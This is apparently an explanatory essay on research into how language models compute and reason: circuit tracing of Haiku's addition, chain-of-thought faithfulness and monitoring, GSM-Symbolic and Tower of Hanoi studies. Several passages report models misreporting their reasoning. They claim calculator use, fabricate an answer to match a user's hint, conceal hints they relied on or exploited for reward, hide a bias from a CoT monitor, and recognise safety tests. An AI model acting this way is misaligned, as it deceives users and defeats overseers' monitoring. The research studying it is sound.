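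The problem also affects systems designed to have a world model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied three systems that learn to predict the effects of their actions. The tasks were simple, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Two systems, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, could score well even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. Their training rewards success at the task, which may allow shortcuts. The third, LeWM, plans its actions using its internal predictions, which were too inaccurate for it to do well.

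## Adding 36 and 59: what a model does and what it says it does

A network trained on orbits outputs only positions, but anyone can ask a chatbot how it reached its answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, checked one such explanation against the model's activations. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, but its activations pointed to a different method.

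### Two paths to 95

Haiku computes the rough size of the sum along one path and its last digit along another. Both paths run in parallel during the single pass through the layers that produces the answer. The table shows the steps in each path, using the researchers' labels for the features.

| Stage | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the numbers | About 30, about 59 | Ends in 6, ends in 9 |
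| Combining them | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The labels are approximate, which is why the numbers on the left do not quite agree. Neither the estimate of about 92 nor the last digit, 5, is enough alone, but together they give 95, the only number ending in 5 that lies within five of 92. The last digit can correct any estimate that is off by less than five. Describing the process as two paths is a simplification, since *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, also reports a path of intermediate precision.

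The features in the middle row work like entries in a memorised addition table. The model needs them because a feature, like a neuron, adds up its inputs and becomes active only if the total is above a threshold, which we can call zero. Suppose one feature had to detect every pair of digits that sums to 5. Its input total would have to be positive for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four inputs in different pairs, so their two input totals must add up to the same positive number. At least one of them is therefore positive, and the feature would wrongly respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The model has to recognise particular combinations of digits first and work out the sum from those.

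Other researchers had found similar mechanisms in language models by different means. Ameisen's team cite Nikankin and colleagues, who studied individual neurons and described arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics", and Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found a version of the Clock method from modular addition. Modular addition is relevant because the last digit of a sum is the sum modulo 10. Ameisen's team think their features largely describe the same calculation as the Clock, divided up differently, although some features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, do not fit a description in terms of waves.

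Haiku's explanation is partly right, because the model does combine the 6 and the 9 to get a final digit of 5. But the researchers found no carried 1, and the model doesn't need one because it also estimates the size of the sum. They also checked that the same features produced the 95 in this conversation as when the model was given only the sum, so the mismatch did not come from a change of prompt. Nothing in training forced the model's explanation to match its method. Lindsey and colleagues point out that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas it learned to add through whatever changes to its weights improved its predictions.

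### How circuit tracing works

The researchers found these paths by circuit tracing. They first trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, as a more readable substitute for the model's neurons. It resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of a layer's neurons from their input, so it imitates a step of the computation. Each of its features can also contribute to the output of all later layers. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. The replacement model uses these features in place of the neurons and keeps the original attention heads.

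The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add error nodes that make up the difference. If the real neurons raise some value by 5.0 and the features raise it by only 4.2, an error node adds the missing 0.8. The researchers also reuse the original model's attention patterns. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but nobody can interpret the error nodes or trace where they come from.

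The next step is to draw an attribution graph, which shows how the features affect one another and the answer. With the attention patterns fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, error nodes and tokens:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two

If the feature for "ends in 9" has an activation of 2 and its weight to the addition-table feature is 0.5, it contributes 1. A short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so a program discards the ones that matter least to the answer. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the amount of behaviour the graph explains by a fifth. The researchers then name the remaining features by looking at text that activates them, and group similar ones by hand.

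The graph describes the replacement model, which might reach the same answer differently from the original model. The last step is therefore to change the features' activations in the original model and check whether the later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph contained an intermediate step for Texas. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

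### Breaking one path at a time

For the sum, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of one group of features at a time. When they reversed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98. Its estimate of the size was intact, but the last digit was now the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Suppressing the rough-size features disrupted the estimate without affecting the last-digit path. The explanation is better supported by the fact that each path can fail without the other than by the answer of 98.

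Ameisen's team also plotted how each feature responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The connections they found for 36 + 59 are part of a more general pattern. For example, features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8 both feed into features for sums that end in 5.

The explanation also holds in text that doesn't write out a sum. The feature for 6 + 9 was active in a list of academic references, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. Researchers still don't know how the model recognises that a reference calls for addition, or how it identifies which numbers to add.

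### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those, they say they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Some of the loss comes from Haiku's transcoder, which had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, so roughly a fifth of what the neurons do went unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues also tested a replacement model without error nodes for a smaller, 18-layer model. It chose the same next token as the original in half the cases, excluding easy ones where the original was more than 80% confident. In another test, they changed activations in both the original and the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies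 grew considerably over further layers.

Error nodes are the biggest problem on strange inputs, where an explanation would be most useful. In one case, someone disguised a request for password-stealing software with odd capitals and scrambled words. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why it refused.

The graph also can't show how the model computes its attention patterns, because the method holds them fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out how the attention heads found that name, a step that earlier methods had explained in simpler models.

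A transcoder may also simplify too much. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, the report of a one-week project, tested one on a toy network whose true circuit was known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, which gave the right output but did not show how the network had reached it. The penalty on active features encouraged this, because the shortcut needs fewer of them. This problem probably doesn't affect the finding that Haiku adds along two paths, since the researchers broke each path separately in the original model, but the number of steps within each path is less certain.

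Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode have since jointly published replications and extensions of the method on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. Free software such as *circuit-tracer*, available on PyPI, lets others build graphs for open models and test them by intervening in the models. Outsiders cannot repeat the addition experiment on Haiku because Anthropic has not released the weights. Ameisen and colleagues found the same structure in their 18-layer model, though less clearly.

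### Reasoning backwards from a suggested answer

Haiku explained its addition only after it had answered, so the explanation could not have affected its answer of 95. A model writes a chain of thought before it answers and can draw on it, so a chain of thought is more likely to be a true account of how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing to check three short examples.

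In the first example, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64. It wrote that the square root of 64 is 8, and the graph showed that it had calculated this. The other two examples required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't work out directly. In one, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. The researchers concluded that it was probably guessing, but they could not rule out a calculation that their method had missed.

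In the last example, the user claimed to have worked out the problem by hand and got 4. Haiku's last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. The graph showed that it divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. The true value is about 0.755, so a reader without a calculator might well have believed it.

When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, Haiku became less likely to write 0.8. They also changed the user's suggestion. In the cosine problem the written reasoning always ended at the new suggestion, whereas in the square-root problem Haiku always got 8, despite some second-guessing. So the graphs correctly predicted which chain of thought a suggestion could corrupt. But Lindsey and colleagues admit that the examples are somewhat artificial and that they had a clear guess about what they would find. The graphs also do not explain why Haiku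 attended to the suggestion.

### Hints that models use and do not mention

Researchers can also test a chain of thought without looking inside the model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Suppose a model answers C to the original question but switches to A when the researchers add a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". The hint has evidently influenced the answer, so a complete account of the reasoning should mention it.

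*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the results of tests that gave models six kinds of hint, including an answer hidden in the question's metadata and one that the model had supposedly obtained without permission. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length was not a sign of honesty. Reinforcement learning for correct answers made models acknowledge hints only modestly more often, and the improvement then levelled off. When such training instead taught models to exploit the hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

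Young repeated the hint test on 12 open models, with 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 answers. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Chen's low figures therefore do not apply to all reasoning models.

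The rates also depend on the method used to measure them. Young cites an earlier analysis in which three automatic methods classified the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than they would by chance.

A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer usually sees no mention of the hint.

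*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes whether the test measures faithfulness at all, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model might read the professor's opinion, reconsider option A and write down the arguments that led it to choose A. Those arguments would be incomplete, but not made up. Searching for mentions can also mislead because a model can refer to a hint that played no part in its reasoning. It is fair to object to calling every omission a false explanation, but someone checking whether a model has used an answer it was not supposed to see still needs the hint to be mentioned.

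### When a model cannot do without its written reasoning

Researchers who want to use chains of thought to monitor models have a stronger reply. In the hint tests, the model can take the answer straight from the prompt, so the text may be a justification for a choice already made. But each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps the model can carry out in sequence. To send a result back to the first layer for more work, the model has to write text. When a hard problem needs more steps than the layers allow, the chain of thought is part of the computation, and someone reading it should learn more than they would in the hint tests.

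Earlier work cited in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that programs that read leading models' chains of thought could reliably catch the models cheating on coding tasks. Attempts to catch models that deliberately underperform had mixed results.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* nevertheless reports failures in cases where the model demonstrably needed its chain of thought to reach the answer, so the text was not just a justification added afterwards. A model asked to choose a supplier might have to write out a long cost calculation but never mention its bias towards one company, because the bias takes no extra steps and can stay in the activations. Monitoring therefore depends on whether the model needs to write down the particular thing the monitor is looking for.

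Developers can influence how informative a model's chain of thought is. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), models trained to keep information about their output in the chain of thought became easier to monitor on three safety benchmarks.

### Words a model is ready to write

If a model's text is unreliable, researchers can try to read its unwritten reasoning directly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced a method for this called the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a model's activations tend to make it write, now or later.

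For each layer, the researchers measure how a tiny change in the activations would alter those of the last layer, at the same token and at every later one. They average this over 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers, *J*. To read an activation *h*, they compute

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here *J* × *h* estimates the activation's typical effect on the last layer, "norm" rescales that estimate, and *W* is the model's own table for turning the last layer into a score for each token. Averaging across prompts matters because an activation may push the model towards a word for reasons specific to one prompt. The average keeps the activation's general tendency to make the model say the word.

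When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. But as the model counted, the lens picked up "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In safety tests, the lens sometimes picked up "fake" or "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. Removing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the test had otherwise missed.

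Gurnee and colleagues call the set of activations made up of a few such words the J-space. When they suppressed it, a model could still write fluently and make many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it did not write down. They compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes a small part of the brain's activity available for thought and speech. They take no position on whether models have experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the results do not settle that question.

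The best evidence that models use these representations comes from a training experiment. Researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although the researchers had not trained that behaviour directly. After the training, words such as "honest" appeared in the J-space, and removing them undid most of the improvement.

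This may explain why Haiku describes its addition incorrectly. Most of a model's features lie outside the J-space. If the features for rough size and last digit do too, Haiku could use them without being able to report them. This is a guess, since the Jacobian lens results come from models other than Haiku.

The lens also doesn't capture everything a model could report. Its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and the basic version finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it might miss a plan that takes several words to describe.

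## Reworded sums and the Tower of Hanoi: how well models reason step by step

A chain of thought can lead a model to the right answer even when it misdescribes how the model got there. Two much-discussed studies from Apple examined how reliable this written reasoning is. One changed details in school mathematics problems, and the other made logic puzzles longer until the models failed. Both reported what looked like basic failures of reasoning, but critics found mistakes in both studies. The studies tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 reason.

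### One school problem in fifty versions

GSM8K is a popular test of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The questions are public, so a model may have seen some in training. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of them into templates in which a program could change the names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each question and gave all 5,000 to 25 models. Each prompt began with eight solved examples, and the models wrote out their steps before answering.

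Harder versions had extra clauses. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $6 + $25, or $31. An extra clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $6 + $7.50 + $10.50, or $24. A second extra clause takes 25% off any bill over $10, which brings the price down to $18.

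The most famous versions have an extra clause that should not change the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88, or 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, and Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, both subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

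The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

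Changing both names and numbers made little difference to the stronger models, and changing only the names lowered accuracy less than changing the numbers. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered every model's accuracy. In one shopping problem, the clause was that prices had been 10% lower the year before. The question asked for this year's total, $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90.

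Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried including in the prompt eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause. Some models did no better, although a few otherwise weaker ones improved a lot. The researchers suggested that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

### Luck and larger numbers

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that much of the drop from new names and numbers could be due to chance. A model that gets 80% of such questions right in the long run will usually score between 72% and 88% on a set of 100. Tested separately, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. They found weak evidence of a decline across the models as a group. But all 25 did significantly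 worse on questions with the irrelevant clause.

The new questions also used larger numbers, which made the arithmetic harder but not the logic. One original question had 62 toys, but its template allowed only totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that the larger numbers in this template would lower the small model Phi-3.5-mini's score by 4.5 percentage points through arithmetic errors alone. Its score across the whole test fell by 5.9 points.

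They had a similar objection to the claim that scores varied more as questions got harder, which Mirzadeh's team had taken as a sign of pattern matching. Scores near 50% naturally vary more than scores near 90%. On 100 independent questions, the standard deviation is 5 points at 50% and 3 points at 90%.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. They accept that the drop is not significant under these statistical assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. In their view, someone should get either every version of a question right or every version wrong, depending on whether they understand it. Gemma2-9B sometimes failed a question it had previously answered correctly when only the names had changed. This is a better argument than the drop in the average, because changing a name doesn't make the arithmetic harder. But it shows only that the model was unreliable,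 and a model that reasons but sometimes makes mistakes could be unreliable too.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the openly released models and accounted for differences in question difficulty. Eight models showed a significant change, compared with about one expected by chance. They confirmed that the new versions of the questions contained larger numbers, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight models.

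Długosz and colleagues then changed the format of the solved examples to find out what had gone wrong. Phi-2's performance no longer dropped when it could write a short program instead of doing the arithmetic itself, so it probably had trouble calculating. Gemma-2b recovered when the examples began by listing the known quantities, which suggests that it had been mixing up what each number referred to. Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which they found no better explanation than patterns copied from training data.

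They caution that these diagnoses rest on the models' answers alone and that confirming them would take activation patching or circuit tracing. The same is true of the original claim of "pattern matching", which describes what happens inside a model, though nobody in this dispute looked inside one. The Clock and Pizza networks used different methods and both added perfectly, so a score is weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

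### Clauses that might matter

The drop caused by the irrelevant clause survived the statistical criticism, but a post on the forum LessWrong, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), examines whether the clauses were irrelevant. Apple had not released those questions, so the post's new test used clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 then removed every question whose clause could reasonably affect the answer, leaving 117 of 945. It kept a question that mentioned a discount on orders of 50 or more anchors, because the discount did not apply to the order in the question, and removed one with a remark that some baskets in a basketball game had turned out to be worth two points instead of three.

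On the full set, the models showed almost the same drop as in the original study. On the 117 filtered questions, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost at most two points, which could easily be chance. The GPT-4o in this test was the version available when the original paper came out, so its smaller drop must be due to the questions, not to two years of progress.

With only 117 questions, the test could miss a drop of a few points, but not one of 32 points like GPT-4o's in 2024. A bigger worry is that language models did the filtering. A clause that leads one model to a wrong answer may also lead another to label the question ambiguous, so the filter may have removed hard questions along with unfair ones. When Claude Opus did the filtering, it kept about 36% of the questions rather than 12%, and the drop still disappeared. The result would be more convincing if people filtered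 the questions.

Ambiguity also can't excuse every failure from 2024, because the kiwi question and the question about this year's prices each have only one sensible answer. But nearly every number in a school problem matters, and a model that has learned this from its training text will tend to use any number it sees. A person who assumes that the questioner mentioned the small kiwis for a reason would tend to give the same wrong answer. There is only weak evidence that the models tested in 2026 are generally unable to ignore irrelevant information, although Opus 4.6 still acted on doubtful clauses often enough to lower its score.

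### Three ranges of difficulty

For the second study, Apple's researchers wanted problems whose length they could control. They also distrusted published mathematics tests. On AIME, an American school competition, the models did worse on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, although people did better. This suggests that the training data included the 2024 problems.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles, and the Tower of Hanoi became the best known. It has three pegs, with a stack of discs on the first and the largest disc at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. The other puzzles involved swapping two colours of checkers, ferrying pairs of people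 across a river, and rearranging stacks of blocks.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on and off. They also compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, and tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model tried every puzzle size 25 times, and a program checked every move. A solution could be longer than necessary, but it failed if it contained an illegal move.

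On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs.

As the puzzles grew, the models wrote longer chains of thought, but around the size where their accuracy collapsed, the chains became shorter again. This was clearest in o3-mini. Most of these chains were well below the length limit, so the models had room to continue. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit but did not establish why the chains got shorter.

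They also extracted the attempted solutions from Claude's chains of thought. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On harder puzzles, it found the correct solution after several wrong attempts. On puzzles past the point where its accuracy collapsed, its chains of thought contained no correct solutions.

The most surprising result was that the models failed at about the same number of discs even when the prompt included the algorithm. To move ten discs, the algorithm moves the top nine to the spare peg, then the largest to its destination, then the nine on top of it. It moves the nine in the same way, starting with the top eight, and so on down to a single disc. Following a method should be easier than finding one, so the models' difficulty seems to have been in carrying it out.

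The number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty across different puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves. But it failed the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs of people, which takes 11 crossings, and made its first mistake by about the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suspect the models had seen few of the larger river puzzles in training, because these are rare on the web.

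### How small errors add up

A long solution gives a model many chances to make a mistake. If every move has the same chance of being right, we can use the formula from the arithmetic tests, with moves in place of digits. The table gives the chance of a solution with no mistakes.

| Discs | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
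| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% | 66% |

A model with 99% accuracy per move would usually solve the puzzle with five discs but almost never with ten, so its score would collapse even though its ability had not changed.

Shojaee and colleagues stress that mistakes came early. With ten discs, the first illegal move typically came within about 100 moves, a tenth of the way through. But a small, constant error rate would produce roughly the same result. At 99% accuracy per move, half of all attempts contain a mistake by move 69, however long the full solution is.

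But a constant error rate can't explain everything. At 99% accuracy per move, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have failed about a quarter of the five-disc puzzles, which it almost always solved. It could get past move 100 with ten discs, but sometimes made a mistake before move 50 with 12. Its accuracy per move therefore seems to have depended on the size of the puzzle. Randomness in choosing tokens wasn't the main cause either. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disc puzzles with the usual randomness, but failed at that size when the researchers made it always choose its most likely token.

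A better experiment would keep each step equally hard and increase only the number of steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tests long execution more directly, using synthetic tasks for both standard and reasoning models. Long tasks are useful because they reveal improvements that short ones barely show. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% raises the score on a five-step task only from 95% to 99.5%, but it raises the number of steps the model can complete half the time from 69 to 693.

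### Which criticisms of the puzzle study hold

Lawsen (2025) published the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, within days. Lawsen says Claude Opus did most of the writing. Lawsen attributes the collapse to the design of the experiment.

Its clearest point is that the river puzzle, with a boat that holds three people, has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee's team had counted these cases as failures, so a model that correctly recognised the puzzle as impossible would have scored zero. The team has since removed them. Its broader result on the river puzzle still holds, because most of the models were already failing at three pairs, which can be solved.

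The argument about output limits is only partly right. Lawsen estimates that each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so a full solution needs about 41,000 tokens for 12 discs and 82,000 for 13. The limit was 64,000 tokens, and the revised study leaves out everything above 12 discs. But eight discs need only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain why models failed at that size.

Lawsen accepts this and argues that models often choose to stop early. In one replication on social media, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Such choices would explain incomplete lists and perhaps the shorter chains of thought, but not the illegal moves that typically occurred around move 40 of the 255-move solution for eight discs.

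Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 discs. The solution takes 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens if a model writes them all out. The models nearly always produced a correct program in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen admits to running too few trials for firm statistics, but the result is easy to believe because the program appears in many textbooks.

For the same reason, it does little to refute the original finding. Shojaee's team had already given the models the algorithm, and the models still failed to execute it. The team argues that letting models use a program would hide the ability they wanted to measure. That is fair if the aim is to measure how long a model can follow a procedure without help, but someone who just wants the puzzle solved would do better to ask for the program.

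The two sides therefore partly disagree about what "reasoning" means. As Lawsen points out, each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy, so a long solution tests reliability more than ingenuity. The experiments are good evidence that reasoning models from early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures in text, but they do not establish a fundamental barrier to reasoning. Newer models may not fail at the same puzzle sizes.

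### Why some problems need written steps

We can work out in theory whether a transformer could solve such puzzles. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a model with 100 layers has about 100 sequential steps of computation to produce each token, however long or hard the question is.

Suppose five cups stand in a row, and the model has to work out their final order after a list of swaps. It could combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, and keep pairing the results until one remains. This takes three rounds for eight swaps and ten rounds for 1,024. But the number of rounds grows with the list, so a network with a fixed number of layers will probably fail once the list is long enough. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that no shortcut avoids this.

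The problem becomes easy if the model can write down the order of the cups after every swap. For each new line, it only has to read the previous order and the next swap. The total number of rounds can then grow with the size of the problem.

According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results imply that transformers without a chain of thought can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve if its size grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The class includes multiplying long numbers but probably not the cups problem.

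*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) studied what intermediate tokens add. According to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P if the number of these tokens can grow as a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows in the same way. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* also cites a proof that a chain of thought lets a transformer with few layers solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

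With no limit on the length of its chain of thought, a transformer can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. In a typical proof, the transformer's text serves as the machine's memory, with tokens that record what the machine writes at each step and which way it moves. The attention heads add up the past moves to find the machine's current position on the tape, then look up what it last wrote there.

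The Tower of Hanoi would work in the same way. Each disc is wherever its latest move put it, so attention heads could recover the whole position from the list of moves. A simple rule then gives the next move. On every other turn, the smallest disc moves one peg along, always in the same direction and wrapping from the last peg to the first. On the turns in between, the next move is the only legal one that doesn't involve the smallest disc. These theorems don't rule out a transformer writing out all 1,023 moves correctly.

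### What a network can express and what it learns

The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they don't guarantee that training will find them. In the cellular automaton experiment, for example, transformers made no progress on the longest rows until researchers nudged their attention heads towards the right tokens.

The proofs also describe idealised transformers. Many assume attention that picks out exactly the right tokens, and none accounts for a model that gets each step right only 99.9% of the time. A real model can therefore fail on a long puzzle that transformers can solve in theory, and such a failure doesn't show that transformers lack the capacity.

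Mirzadeh's team fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 school problems with one extra clause to test whether training helps. The model got slightly better at new problems of this kind but worse at problems with two extra clauses. The researchers took this as a sign that more training data would not improve reasoning. One small model is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and another of their results counts against it. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 94% on problems with two extra clauses, so some combination of size, data and training method had produced the ability that Phi-3.5 lacked.

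*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* mentions work that calculates how long a chain of thought must be for various algorithmic problems. A model that writes less than the minimum for such a problem can't compute the correct answer in every case. A model that cuts its reasoning short as problems get longer may therefore be certain to fail on some of them. This doesn't show whether the model stops because it can't continue or because training has taught it to stop early.

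### Research mathematics in late 2026

By late 2026, the best models could solve problems far harder than school mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched that level in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the one remaining problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the level saturated, meaning that scores on it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

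The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch revised the test between them. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the errors can't explain most of the rise. Even if they had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to answer correctly, a perfect model would still have scored 58%.

Such results are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models merely repeat reasoning steps they have seen before, unless "repeat" is defined broadly enough to include much of what mathematicians do. We can't tell from them how GPT-6 Astra found its answers.

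They also don't show how well it would do at the Tower of Hanoi without a program. A hard mathematics problem may need one unusual idea and a few dozen careful steps, whereas ten discs need 1,023 easy moves in a row. A model with 99.9% accuracy per step would complete 50 steps without a mistake 95% of the time, but 1,023 steps only 36% of the time. It might do better by finding and correcting its mistakes before it answers.

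To find out, researchers could repeat the puzzles on current models, leaving out the impossible cases and any that exceed the output limit. They should report accuracy per move as well as the share of puzzles solved, and count illegal moves separately from lists of moves that a model left unfinished. Some puzzles should have unfamiliar rules, so that models can't solve them with a memorised method.

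## ARC puzzles: performance on unfamiliar problems

A model can do well on questions it has never seen and still fail on a new kind of question. Suppose nearly every cow in a set of training photographs stands in a field. A network can then recognise most of the cows by looking for grass. It will pass a test on more photographs from the same source, but miss a cow on a beach, and it may report a cow in an empty meadow. In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues called this shortcut learning, where a network relies on a pattern that holds in its training data but fails elsewhere. The orbit network similarly predicted positions without the law of gravity.

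A test made of familiar questions can't expose a shortcut, because the shortcut works on them. Rewording a school problem makes it only slightly less familiar. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, whose puzzles are less familiar still. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples. Two harder versions followed. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, runs the tests and offers prizes for beating them.

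### Inferring a rule from a few grids

An ARC puzzle shows several pairs of grids, each up to 30 cells wide and high, in ten colours. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must produce the result for one more starting grid. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the latest version, solving the puzzles requires only basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry, so a large store of facts doesn't help.

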